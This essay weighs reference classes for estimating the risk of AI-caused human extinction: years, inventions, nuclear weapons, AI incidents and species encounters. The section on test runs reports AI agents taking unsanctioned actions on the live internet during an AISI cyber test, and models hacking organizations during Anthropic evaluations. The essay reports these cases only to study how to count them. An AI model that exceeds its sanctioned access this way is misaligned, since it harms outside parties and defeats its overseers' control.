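Choosing a year to start counting from is harder for estimates of AI catastrophe than for forecasts of AGI. AI research was founded at the Dartmouth conference of 1956, and researchers have been working towards AGI ever since. The first AI system that could have killed everyone has no comparable date, and it may not exist yet. Faster growth in computation could bring that date closer, but a forecast of when AGI will arrive is not enough alone to estimate how dangerous it will be.

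### How fast would AI act?

The choice of time measure also matters for the period after advanced AI arrives. Freitas-Groff faced this problem when he used humans' effect on other species as a guide to AI's effect on humans. Humans took tens of thousands of years to wipe out many large animals, and he wanted to know how much of that effect to expect from AI in its first ten or fifty years.

On a *biological clock*, AI would cause extinctions at the same speed as a new species. The first humans had almost no effect on other species in their first fifty years, so the estimate based on them is about zero for both periods. The estimate based on invasive mammals, such as those people brought to islands, is higher. Freitas-Groff assumed that these mammals caused extinctions at a constant rate for 200 years, which puts a twentieth of the effect in the first ten years.

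A *computational clock* measures time by the amount of computation performed. Freitas-Groff estimated how much computation all human brains had done by the time of the large-animal extinctions and by the modern period. He then used a forecast of AI computing power to estimate the chance that AI would perform each amount of additional computation within ten years. The chance was about 25% for the earlier extinctions and 22% for modern ones. He used 100% for the chance within fifty years.

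Suppose the humans-and-animals comparison gives a 50% chance of extinction in the long run, which was the share of large-animal species that humans wiped out in one of his sources. The two clocks then give:

| Clock | First ten years | First fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | about 0% | about 0% |
| Computational | 12% | 50% |

The 12% reflects a one in four chance that ten years will bring enough computation for AI to complete all of the damage, not a prediction that AI would complete a quarter of it. Freitas-Groff ignores the chance of partial completion. For the fifty-year estimates he gives the two clocks equal weight, which would make the figure 25%. That figure averages over a disagreement about speed, so nobody who was confident in either clock would give it as their own estimate.

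Which clock is more accurate depends on what would limit AI. If the main limit is thinking, more computation means faster action, which favors the computational clock. But Freitas-Groff gives substantial weight to the biological clock because AI may need calendar time to persuade people, or to kill large numbers of them. The human record doesn't settle which is right. Most of the computation that human brains did before the large animals disappeared went into ordinary life, so the total may far exceed what the extinctions required. But people also had to walk to new continents and raise enough children to fill them, and more thinking would not have made the children grow up faster.

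## Counting by technologies, inventions and AI systems

Many people who doubt that AI will end humanity argue from the history of technology and don't count years at all. Spelled out, their argument is:

1. Many past inventions gave reasonable people at the time some ground to fear the end of humanity.
2. None of those inventions ended it.
3. Superhuman AI is one more invention of that kind.
4. So superhuman AI will probably not end humanity.

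The reassurance in "probably" depends on how many inventions came before. The Jeffreys estimate of the risk from the next invention is 25% after a single feared invention, 5% after nine and 0.6% after 81. People who make the argument rarely give a number. Some mean that the risk is close to zero, which a record of nine inventions wouldn't support.

Freitas-Groff thinks technologies may be the reference class where superhuman AI most obviously belongs. But he gives this class far less weight than comparisons with new species or with known threats such as asteroids, because he finds it less informative.

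### Three counts from one timeline

Freitas-Groff first counted the inventions in Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions for which he could construct a story about how they might cause an extinction-scale catastrophe. He then counted the distinct categories among them, apparently without adding a category for an invention that only made an older one obsolete. For a third count, he worked out what share of today's emerging technologies people plausibly describe as extinction risks, and used that share to estimate how many past technologies he would have found threatening.

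His tables give probabilities, but we can recover the number of trials by solving the Jeffreys estimate backwards. If p = 1/(2n + 2), then n = 1/(2p) − 1:

| What he counted | Chance of extinction from the next one, first 50 years | Implied past trials | 99th-percentile bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening inventions | 0.61% | 81 | 5.5% |
| Distinct categories | 5.0% | 9 | 40% |
| Past technologies, judged by today's share | 6.3% | 7 | 49% |

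He calculated the bounds with a different formula, and solving that one backwards gives the same three values of n.

He also estimates the chance of extinction in the first ten years after an invention. These estimates are slightly lower, at 0.54%, 4.5% and 5.9%, and imply about 91, 10 and 7.5 past trials. They are probably lower because more inventions count as trials over the shorter period. An invention from 1990, for example, has completed its first ten years but not its first fifty.

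If so, the fifty-year risk is higher than the ten-year risk only because fewer inventions are old enough to count, not because the calculation reflects the extra forty years in which something could go wrong. If the yearly danger were constant, the fifty-year figure for a single invention would be nearly five times the ten-year figure, but here it is only 12% higher. A forecaster who thinks the danger from AI will last for decades should therefore not treat the 0.61% as a measure of how risk builds up over time.

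### How dangerous could the past have been?

The bounds in the last column answer a different question from the estimates. Each one is the risk per trial at which a record with no extinctions would have had only a 1% chance of occurring. For n trials, the formula is

1 − 0.01^(1/n)

If every threatening invention had carried a 5.5% risk of extinction, humanity would have had a 1% chance of surviving 81 of them. Freitas-Groff regards these figures as definite upper bounds.

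How sure we can be that the true risk is below 5.5% depends on our prior. A forecaster with Laplace's prior would be about 99% sure of this, while one with the Jeffreys prior would be 99% sure that the risk was below 4.0%.

Counting by category puts only a very loose upper bound on the risk from each new category of threatening technology. If each had a one in ten chance of ending humanity, humanity would still survive all nine 39% of the time. Even at three in ten, the chance of surviving all nine would be 4%, which is unlikely but not absurd. Humanity's survival through nine categories therefore can't show that threatening technologies have been safe. Counting 81 separate inventions makes the case for safety stronger, but only if those inventions were independent tests.

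### One technology, ten states or 81 years

Nuclear weapons show how hard it is to say what a separate test is. They have not caused human extinction, and a forecaster can enter that fact in the record as one trial or as many:

| Unit | Past trials | Chance on the next trial | What the next trial is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 1 | 25% | The next technology like nuclear weapons |
| State | 10 | 4.5% | The next state to build them |
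| Year since 1945 | 81 | 0.61% | The next year |

(The ten states include Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and South Africa, which dismantled its own.)

The three estimates apply the same formula to the same history but refer to different future events. The yearly figure builds up to about 21% over the next fifty years, although it looks the most reassuring of the three.

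Mixing units distorts the estimate. Suppose nuclear weapons are one of the nine categories of threatening technology. If a forecaster counts nuclear weapons by the year and the other eight categories as single trials, n rises from 9 to 89 and the estimate for AI falls from 5% to 0.56%. The estimate falls only because the forecaster counted nuclear weapons by the year and AI once. If AI also gets one trial for each of its first fifty years, the estimate is about 20%. If the other eight categories get a trial for every year since their invention, n may run into the thousands, and the forecaster is counting years again.

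The right unit depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes mainly from the first use, because nobody yet knows what the technology will do, each technology is one trial. If it comes mainly from reckless owners, each owner is a trial. If it comes mainly from crises and accidents, the trials should be years of exposure or, better still, the crises and accidents. All three sources of danger are plausible for both nuclear weapons and AI. For AI, the corresponding units would be the first superhuman system, each developer and each year of use.

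### Technologies still in use

When a forecaster counts each owner as a trial, most of the trials are unfinished. Nine of the ten states that built nuclear weapons still have them and could use them, so only South Africa's trial is over. Counting only completed trials would leave n = 1 and raise the estimate for the next state from 4.5% to 25%.

That rule is too strict, because nuclear-armed states have existed for decades without causing extinction, which is some evidence of safety. Freitas-Groff's fixed windows are a reasonable compromise. If a trial is the first fifty years of an invention, the nuclear trial ended in 1995 and humanity survived it. The forecaster doesn't need to know whether nuclear weapons will cause extinction later, as long as the question about AI is also limited to its first fifty years.

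A fixed window leaves out inventions younger than the window, but counting each as part of a trial would make little difference to the estimate. The gap between the counts of 91 and 81 suggests that about ten threatening inventions were between ten and fifty years old when Freitas-Groff made his count. If their average age was 30, they had completed three-fifths of the fifty-year window on average. Together they would add six trials, which would lower the estimate from 0.61% to 0.57%.

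Dangers that appear after the window closes matter more. Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712. Fifty years later, nobody had reason to suspect that burning coal would warm the planet, and a forecaster would have recorded the engine as a completed trial without a disaster. Climate change has not caused extinction either, but the example shows that a technology's most serious effects can take more than fifty years to become visible. Longer windows would catch more of these effects but leave fewer finished trials.

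### What looked threatening at the time?

Once the window is settled, someone still has to decide which inventions were threatening. For the argument to work, these must be inventions that looked dangerous before anyone knew how they would turn out, because people are in that position with AI. Freitas-Groff selected the inventions in 2023, knowing that none of them had ended humanity, and he says the definition is subjective.

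Hindsight can bias the list in either direction. A modern reader may leave out an invention that turned out to be harmless because it no longer seems frightening, which makes n too small and the estimate too high. But an imaginative reader can invent a frightening story about almost anything, and a long list of far-fetched threats makes n too large and the estimate too low.

The count based on today's technologies is meant to avoid the influence of hindsight. It uses people's present fears and assumes that past technologies would have looked threatening at the same rate, which is hard to check. The same person, working from the same timeline, gets seven threatening technologies this way and 81 by picking inventions from the list, which changes the estimate about tenfold.

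Ideally, a past invention would count only if it seemed as threatening in its day as AI does now, but few may meet that standard. If a forecaster counted only inventions that leading experts had publicly feared could cause a worldwide disaster, and found three, the estimate for AI would be 12.5%.

Not every serious fear makes a useful trial. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists asked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that it could not. If they were right, the test carried no such risk, and surviving it is no evidence about real risks. But a forecaster can't exclude every fear that proved groundless, because the argument depends on how often fears prove groundless. A fair rule would exclude a fear only if people had ruled it out before the invention came into use.

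The same difficulty arises for events that have happened before, because the estimate still depends on which inventions are counted in the denominator. Freitas-Groff used the same timeline to estimate the chance that an invention transforms the world as much as writing or the Industrial Revolution did. His estimate is 17.8% for an invention that looked potentially transformative beforehand and 1.25% for any historic invention, a fourteenfold difference.

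### If inventions become more dangerous

All these counts give an ancient invention the same weight as a recent one. If inventions have become more dangerous, surviving the early ones is weaker evidence about AI.

Suppose each threatening invention is 5% more dangerous than the one before. Measured against the next invention, the latest past one counts as 1/1.05 of a trial, the one before it as 1/1.05², and so on back to the first. For a growth rate g, the whole record is worth

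(1 − (1 + g)^(−n))/g

trials. With g at 5%, 81 inventions are worth just under 20 trials, and the estimate for the next one rises from 0.61% to 2.4%. With g at 10%, they are worth ten trials, and the estimate is 4.5%.

A record of any length counts as at most 1/g trials. At 5% growth, a thousand past inventions would count as only 20 trials. A forecaster who believes in this kind of steady growth therefore can't lower the estimate much by finding more historical examples.

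Forecasters can't tell from the extinction record whether new technologies are becoming more dangerous, because every entry is zero. They have to estimate g from other evidence, such as the number of people killed by accidents or attacks with each technology. The most destructive weapons became more powerful between the invention of gunpowder and the hydrogen bomb, but most inventions are not weapons, and people have also become better at testing products, treating disease and responding to disasters.

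### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares the history of invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, for beneficial technologies, or a shade of grey, for technologies that do harm as well as good. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy.

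Urns are also the standard illustration of Laplace's rule, and at first the comparison supports counting inventions. If the urn is well mixed, 81 draws without a black ball are good evidence that black balls are rare. Attributing the draws to luck doesn't weaken that evidence, because a run this long would be very unlikely if black balls were common.

The total risk grows as people invent more threatening technologies. The ten or so threatening inventions that separate Freitas-Groff's two totals appeared over about forty years, a rate of 25 a century. After 91 trials, the chance that at least one of the next 25 causes extinction within ten years of its invention is about 11%. For the next 1,000, it is about 71%. Someone who uses the count to argue that AI will probably be safe can therefore also agree with Bostrom that humanity will probably draw a black ball eventually.

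There is disagreement about whether the urn is well mixed. Inventors can't draw at random, because they can only find what is within reach. A nuclear weapon, for example, was out of reach until people had both modern physics and heavy industry. If the black balls lie near the bottom, balls drawn from the top provide little evidence about them. In that case the trials are not exchangeable, and there is no basis for applying the 0.61% estimate to the next draw.

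Bostrom also considers how close a draw came to being black. He imagines a world in which anyone could have made a nuclear weapon from ordinary materials, and points out that scientists could not have known this was impossible until they made the relevant discoveries. In the count, nuclear weapons are one trial with no extinction, the same as an invention that could never have hurt many people. A forecaster could instead count them as a fraction of an extinction. Using a tenth raises the nine-category estimate from 5% to 6%, and using a half raises it to 10%. These fractions are only illustrative, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure the right one.

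Bostrom also considers a different event. He sets the threshold for devastation at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. A technology could pass that threshold without coming close to killing everyone, so a low estimate of extinction risk does not rebut his concern.

### AI companies and their incidents

In the counts so far, AI is a single ball or a single invention. A forecaster can also count companies, systems or test runs within AI, where things have already gone wrong.

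Freitas-Groff used a public database of AI incidents and counted the incidents its classifiers had labelled critical. An incident was critical if many people died or nearly died, or if it seriously disrupted financial, property, social or political interests on a national or global scale, or nearly did so. He found that 0.034% of AI companies since 1982 had a reported critical incident, compared with 11% of major AI companies.

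He also calculated that if these companies' histories ran again, at least one critical incident would occur 99.3% of the time among all companies and 65% of the time among the major ones. Together with the rates, these percentages imply that about five of the 14,500 companies had a critical incident, and that the higher rate, for major companies, is based on just one company out of nine.

The two rates differ more than 300-fold because a small start-up and a company with products in millions of homes each count as one company. The 0.034% rate is more relevant to the next start-up and the 11% rate to the next large developer, though the 11% is rough because it is based on only nine companies. Freitas-Groff also gives yearly rates of 4% per AI patent and 1.6% per AI publication. Taken literally, these would mean thousands of critical incidents a year, which doesn't fit the record he calls sparse.

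All these figures rely on company data from 2022, and the industry has changed a great deal since then. They also describe incidents far less severe than extinction, and he considers this reference class uninformative about extinction.

The AI Incident Database has grown since then, and its *Incident 1633* records a case from July 2026. Other entries include a search engine's defamatory autocomplete suggestions, a facial recognition trial at the Notting Hill Carnival and a robot that killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant. A total of such different events is hard to interpret, and there is no matching count of how many AI systems people used or how often. A rising total could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that people are using it more or that they are reporting more of what goes wrong.

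### Nineteen actions in 122 test runs

Test runs are easier to use because the testers know how many there were. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, disclosed that some of the seven models in a cybersecurity test had acted outside its limits. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, which occurred in a single run. Nine of the ten runs were therefore of Mythos 5.

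| Unit | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Run, all models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% |
| Action, all models | 19 in 122 runs | 0.16 per run |
| Model | 2 of 7 | 29% |
| Run of Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| Run of GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% |
| Run of the other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% |

A tester can use the 8.2% to estimate how often to expect trouble in the same test with the same mix of models, and the 0.16 to estimate how many actions there will be to investigate. The 29% measures how widespread the behaviour was among the models, but it gives one run of GPT-5.6 Sol the same weight as nine runs of Mythos 5.

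The numerator is as open to choice as the denominator, since the same events can count as 19, 10 or one. AISI says the 19 actions were not separate incidents and came mainly from one line of activity by one agent. The AI Incident Database lists the whole episode as one incident, and its rules group similar later cases with the first as "variants".

The runs were not fully independent either. According to AISI, one agent left material online that later agents found and used, so a problem in one run could make a problem in another more likely. This weakens the comparison between models. If the runs had been independent and the two models equally prone to such actions, a split at least this lopsided towards Mythos 5 would have had less than a 2% chance, but links between runs make such a split more likely.

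The zero for the other five models needs similar caution. After 44 runs without an unsanctioned action, the Jeffreys estimate of the chance of one in the next run is 1.1%. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined several models in simulated versions of the test. The problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other providers showed similar results.

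A much larger set of tests gives a much lower rate. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents involving six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. That is about one run in 23,500, or one incident per 47,000 runs. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers all three incidents in a single entry, and counting entries would lower the rate to one in 141,006.

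The British rate per run is about 1,900 times the rate in Anthropic's review, but this ratio doesn't measure how much more dangerous the models were, because the test conditions and the events counted were different. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat exceeding its task as the only way to succeed. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic looked specifically for signs that models had been able to reach the internet from inside their test environments.

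The denominator can vary even within one institute's data. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* says that AISI also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations for similar behaviour. If that search found nothing, adding the transcripts would lower the rate per run from 8.2% to about 0.025%. But runs in which the behaviour was impossible should not be counted, and many of those tests may have involved weaker models or given them no chance to act on the internet.

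For the same reason, none of these figures is a rate of catastrophe. Counting human extinctions instead would not give a meaningful rate, because there is no reason to think that any of these runs could have caused one. With no extinctions in any run, the Jeffreys estimate would be 0.41% per run from the British tests and 0.00035% from Anthropic's, and a laboratory could lower its estimate just by running more tests.

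The 8.2% is at most a starting point for estimating the probability of catastrophe. A forecaster would also need to know how often models take such actions in ordinary use, how often the actions succeed, and how often success leads to serious harm and then to catastrophe. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is outside its tests. It also found no resulting real-world harm, so its record has no cases from which to estimate how often an unsanctioned action leads to a disaster of any size.

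## Counting by species

The records of years, inventions and test runs contain no human extinctions, so estimates drawn from them depend heavily on the prior. Because other species die out regularly, a forecaster who treats humans as one species among many has extinctions to count.

An extinction rate "per species" can describe either how long species usually last or what share of them die out when a more capable species arrives. The figures range from 0.0001% per century to 88% per arrival.

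### How long species last

If a species died out after 200,000 years, its record contains one extinction in 200,000 years, a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year. Toby Ord estimated natural risk partly from lifetimes like this, and Freitas-Groff tabulates the results:

| Record | Per year | Per century |
|---|---|---|
| Neanderthals | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.05% |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.025% |
| *Homo habilis* | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.02% |
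| Typical mammal species | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.01% |
| *Homo erectus* | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.006% |
| Mass extinctions | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0001% |

The first five rates are within a factor of ten of each other, and the rate of 0.017% per century estimated from humanity's survival falls among them. The last rate is much lower because it counts only mass extinctions, which happen about once every 100 million years, and most species die out at other times.

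These rates are a reasonable guide to the risk from natural hazards but a poor one to the risk from a new competitor, as the Neanderthals' extinction shows. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* dates the spread of modern humans across Eurasia to about 45,000 years ago and the disappearance of the Neanderthals to between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago. One extinction in roughly 5,000 years of contact is a rate of 2% a century, forty times the lifetime rate in the table. The lifetime rate is lower because it spreads the same extinction over a much longer period, most of which Neanderthals spent without modern humans nearby.

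A single species is too little evidence for the 2% to be a useful estimate, and modern humans may not have caused the extinction. To learn how a new competitor affects other species, a forecaster needs data on many species that have faced one.

### The large animals that met humans

Humans are the obvious newcomer to study. *Megafauna biomass tradeoff as a driver of Quaternary and future extinctions* (Barnosky, 2008) estimates that half of all mammal species heavier than 44 kilograms, known as megafauna, died out between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, as humans spread around the world. Two-thirds of megafauna genera (groups of closely related species) also died out.

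Freitas-Groff takes 50% as the share of species that die out when humans arrive. But he also considers other intelligent animals, which haven't caused any extinctions that he knows of. There are eight living species of great ape, including humans. If one of them wiped out half of the megafauna and the other seven wiped out nothing, the average is 50% divided by eight, or 6.25%. Dividing by the roughly 450 living species of primate gives 0.11%. He then repeats the calculation with genera:

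| Newcomers counted | Share of species lost | Share of genera lost |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 50% | 67% |
| Great apes (8 species, 4 genera) | 6.25% | 16.8% |
| Primates (450 species, 72 genera) | 0.11% | 0.93% |

The highest figure is about 600 times the lowest, although all six come from the same extinctions.

A genus survives if any of its species does, yet the share of genera lost is higher than the share of species because the lost genera had few species. Barnosky counts at least 178 lost species in about 101 genera, an average of fewer than two each. If those were two-thirds of all the genera, the 183 surviving species belonged to about 50 genera, an average of nearly four each. Humans are the only living species in their genus, so human extinction would also be the loss of a genus.

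### What is one trial?

The count could treat each newcomer, each incumbent or each meeting between them as one trial.

If each incumbent species counts as one trial, there are about 361 trials, and 178 of them ended in extinction. All 178 extinctions are associated with the same newcomer, humans, so they are good evidence about what humans do to large mammals but much weaker evidence about what newcomers do in general.

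If each newcomer counts as a trial and humans are the only newcomer, there has been one trial, and it led to widespread extinctions. The Jeffreys estimate that the next newcomer will do the same is 1.5/2, or 75%. Multiplying by the 50% chance that any given incumbent is among the victims gives 38%. By the same calculation, counting the eight great apes as newcomers gives 8.3%, and counting 450 primates gives 0.17%. Allowing for the small number of newcomers makes the estimates less extreme, but they still differ more than 200-fold.

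Dividing by eight implicitly counts pairs of one ape species and one megafauna species. Eight ape species and 361 megafauna species make 2,888 pairs, of which 178, or about 6%, ended in extinction. But most of those pairs never met. Orangutans never competed with mammoths, for example, and counting that pair as an encounter the mammoth survived makes newcomers look safer than they are.

Counting only real meetings avoids this problem, and Barnosky gives the losses by continent:

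| Continent | Megafauna genera lost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 14 of 16 | 88% |
| South America | 50 of 60 | 83% |
| North America | 34 of 47 | 72% |
| Eurasia | 9 of 26 | 35% |
| Africa | 10 of 48 | 21% |

These losses include genera that survived on another continent. The rows add up to 117 losses in 197 meetings, or 59%. Humans evolved in Africa, so they never arrived there as newcomers, and leaving Africa out raises the figure to 72%. Also leaving out Eurasia, where other human species had already lived for hundreds of thousands of years, raises it to 80%.

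The continents differ too much to be exchangeable trials. Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, compared losses country by country and found a strong link to the history of human species in each place. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, describe one possible reason for this link. African animals may have adapted to human hunters as the hunters slowly improved, while Australian animals had no chance to adapt before skilled hunters arrived.

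If that is right, a forecaster should give more weight to Africa if they expect AI to improve gradually, with time for people to respond, and to Australia if they expect a sudden jump. But Africa's low figure may be misleading, because its most vulnerable species could have died out before the count begins. Svenning and colleagues note that sabre-toothed cats and the largest tortoises disappeared from Africa much earlier.

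The estimate also depends on which incumbents are included. Among plant-eating mammals weighing a tonne or more, 46 of 57 species (81%) died out, according to Svenning and colleagues, while very few species weighing between 1 and 9 kilograms died out. If we count all mammals, using Barnosky's figure of 4,629 living species, the 178 megafauna extinctions are a loss of less than 4%. Humans weigh enough to count as megafauna, but weight mattered because large animals breed slowly and were worth hunting. AI would have no reason to hunt humans for meat, though slow breeding would still make it harder for us to recover from a disaster.

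*Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* reconstructed the population histories of 139 surviving species of large animals from their DNA and found that 91% had declined. It estimated that the total number of large animals fell by more than 90% over 50,000 years. A forecaster who counted severe population loss instead of extinction would get a much higher rate from the same animals.

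### Cats, rabbits and island birds

Animals that people introduce to islands offer many more newcomers to count. Freitas-Groff includes them because they suddenly bring new abilities into an ecosystem, even though they aren't necessarily more intelligent than the native species.

*Avian extinction and mammalian introductions on oceanic islands* (Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues, 2004) studied birds on 220 islands. Bird species were more likely to have disappeared from islands where more species of predatory mammal had become established after European colonisation. From these data, Freitas-Groff estimates that each additional predator species raises a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, and that additional plant-eating mammal species do not raise it.

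Each trial is a bird species meeting one more species of predator. If AI counts as one predator species, the estimated risk is 0.6%. If it counts as 100, and each adds an independent 0.6% risk, the total is about 44%. But the predators' effects aren't independent. Blackburn and colleagues found that the number of introduced predator species does not predict how many bird species are threatened today, apparently because the vulnerable ones have already gone. Later predators therefore find fewer species they can wipe out.

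Predators also differ in how dangerous they are. Medina (2011), in *Global review of invasive cat impacts on endangered vertebrates*, attributes at least 14% of bird, mammal and reptile extinctions worldwide to feral cats on islands. An average over all predators understates the danger from cats and overstates the danger from less effective hunters, so the 0.6% figure is useful only to someone who has no idea which predator AI resembles.

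The event is also different, because a bird that disappears from one island may survive on another. For species that live on only one island, local loss is extinction, and Blackburn and colleagues found that predators had a greater effect on these species. Humans live on every large landmass except Antarctica, so the human equivalent of losing an island population would usually be a regional catastrophe.

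### Does a chimpanzee count?

The choice of whether to divide by one, eight or 450 matters more than anything else in the species count. Dividing by eight or 450 is right only if the arrival of each other ape or primate species was a fair test of what a more intelligent newcomer does.

A common argument for worrying about AI is that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, replies that chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice, despite being much more intelligent. Greater intelligence doesn't always bring power, and a forecaster who counts only humans leaves out the cases in which it didn't.

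The same example can support the opposite conclusion. If chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice and still have no power over them, then the kind of intelligence matters more than the amount. Humans can make long-term plans, cooperate in large groups and pass on what they learn, so each generation starts with better tools than the last. Chimpanzees can do little of this. Superhuman AI, by definition, could do all of it, and most of the other primates would then be irrelevant as comparisons.

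The 450 also includes many species that never had an advantage in intelligence. A new species of lemur isn't usually much more intelligent than the lemurs already there, so it doesn't meet Freitas-Groff's own definition of a relatively superintelligent newcomer. He admits that some primates don't belong in the count, but expects intelligent animals outside the group, such as marine mammals, to make up for them. Even so, 450 living species probably weren't each much more intelligent than the species around them when they appeared.

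Eight is easier to defend as a compromise. Dividing by eight amounts to assuming that AI has a one in eight chance of having the kind of advantage that humans had, and is otherwise harmless. Dividing by 450 makes that chance one in 450. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% should halve the 50% loss to 25%, regardless of how many ape species are alive. Looking at what AI systems can do is a better way to estimate the chance than counting primate species.

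Extinct species of *Homo* are a fairer test than lemurs because they made tools and hunted. Barnosky reports that they lived alongside Eurasian megafauna for at least 400,000 years without causing significant extinctions. If there were about 18 species of *Homo* and only ours caused mass losses, the average across them is 50% divided by 18, or 2.8%. But Svenning and colleagues cite emerging evidence that human-driven losses began with species before *Homo sapiens*.

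### How much of the loss did humans cause?

The calculations so far treat every megafauna extinction as caused by humans, but some would have happened anyway. At the typical mammal extinction rate of one in a million species a year, about 4.6% of the 361 species, or about 17, would have died out over 47,000 years. Excluding them lowers the loss from about 50% to 45%.

Svenning and colleagues find little support for the idea that climate change caused more of the extinctions. Earlier ice ages were just as severe, but the large animals survived them. The losses also came at different times on different continents, usually around or after the time modern humans arrived. Elephants and their relatives lived in Europe continuously for 18 million years before disappearing in the last 10,000 years or so.

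Other researchers are less sure. *Quantitative global analysis of the role of climate and people* treated human arrival on five landmasses as separate cases and found that models combining arrival with climate fitted the extinctions best. In *Destructive by nature?*, Cardini (2025) cites two recent modelling studies that reached opposite conclusions, one blaming humans and the other the climate. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* also describes the relative roles of humans and climate as extensively debated.

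If half of the extinctions would have happened without humans, the 50% falls to 25%. That correction is large, but it matters less than the choice between counting humans and counting all primates. If the extinctions had a combined cause, humans could still have played a decisive role, as Cardini notes, by tipping the balance for animals already under stress. But each trial would then be the arrival of humans during rapid climate change, and the record would be weaker evidence about a newcomer that arrived in calmer conditions.

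### Other human species

Mammoths and island birds were very unlike the newcomers that threatened them. A reader responding to Freitas-Groff's estimates suggested that other human species would be a closer comparison, because they lived much as *Homo sapiens* did and needed many of the same resources. AI that did human work might compete with people more directly than people competed with elephants.

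Freitas-Groff replied that he had considered this class but found the true rate too unclear to include. Of about 18 species of *Homo*, he thought one, the Neanderthals, might have died out because of modern humans. He found the evidence for *Homo floresiensis*, a small human species from Flores, Indonesia, too rough to count. One in 18 is 5.6%, or 7.9% by the Jeffreys estimate, close to his figure for the average great ape.

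Eighteen is the wrong denominator for encounters with modern humans. Freitas-Groff notes that most of these species disappeared long before the megafauna did and that many never met modern humans, so those species shouldn't count as having survived an encounter. At least three species or populations, all now extinct, were still alive when modern humans were spreading out of Africa: the Neanderthals, the Denisovans of Asia and *Homo floresiensis*. The Jeffreys estimate is 12.5% if modern humans caused none of these three extinctions, 38% if they caused one, and 88% if they caused all three.

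So the estimate depends on why these populations disappeared, and recent work hasn't settled the question even for the Neanderthals. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* lists four groups of explanations, which can overlap: population dynamics, the environment, competition and interbreeding.

Evidence suggests that the Neanderthals were already vulnerable. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* found that their range in Europe had shrunk and then expanded again, which left the last populations genetically very similar. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* compares estimates of the total Neanderthal population ranging from 5,000 to 150,000. Its model suggests that a large, dense population would have survived unless it had suddenly collapsed. There are now more than eight billion humans, so a newcomer that could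 wipe out a small, scattered population might not be able to wipe us out.

*Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* finds that the area suitable for Neanderthals was stable or growing while their numbers fell, which is evidence against habitat loss as a simple explanation. It describes direct violence between Neanderthals and modern humans as unproven, but suggests that modern humans could have pushed Neanderthals out of the best places just by living there. It cites the ecological principle that two species can't indefinitely occupy the same niche in a uniform environment. Freitas-Groff notes that this principle resembles some arguments about AI, but thinks the principle has little empirical support.

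Interbreeding complicates whether the Neanderthals' disappearance counts as an extinction, as well as what caused it. *Human dispersal into East Eurasia* reviews the genetic evidence that Neanderthals both died out and interbred with *Homo sapiens*. If the larger population mostly absorbed them, they disappeared as a distinct people without anyone having to kill them. Freitas-Groff does not count absorption as extinction, which seems right for AI, since the event in question is the death of all humans. A forecaster who excludes absorption must lower the numerator for Neanderthals accordingly.

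Other human species are probably the best match for humans as incumbents, but their record is the smallest and least certain. A range of 12.5% to 88% is too wide to improve much on a guess.

### Where the comparison fails

The strongest reason to think these figures are too high is that people build AI. As Carlsmith points out, chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, but humans can control many parts of the process that produces AI. They can test a system before releasing it, change how they train it or decide not to build it. Developers may not use that control well enough, however, and Carlsmith finds the similarities between evolution and current training methods "somewhat sobering".

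Humans and AI systems also depend on each other in ways that predators and prey don't. A hunter gains from killing an animal because he can eat it. AI systems run on electricity and computer chips that people supply, so an AI that killed everyone too early would lose what it needs to keep running. That protection would last only until machines could produce the electricity and chips themselves. People, in turn, may come to rely on AI so heavily that they can't switch it off, a problem animals never had with hunters.

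Domestic animals suggest what might happen to a species that depends on another. Wild aurochs died out, but their descendants survive as cattle because people found them useful. Cattle would count as survivors in a record of extinctions, but as losers in a record of who controls the land. If something similar happened to humans, it would be a takeover without extinction.

Freitas-Groff accepts that hunting and disease may have no counterpart in AI, but treats them as examples of a more general pattern, in which a species uses its surroundings without regard to its neighbours. On this view, the newcomer's aims matter. According to Svenning and colleagues, Europe's beaver and bison populations have each grown more than 160-fold since the 1960s, partly because people became more willing to live alongside large animals. Humans did not become less powerful in that time, so a count based only on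 capability would not distinguish modern conservationists from Ice Age hunters.

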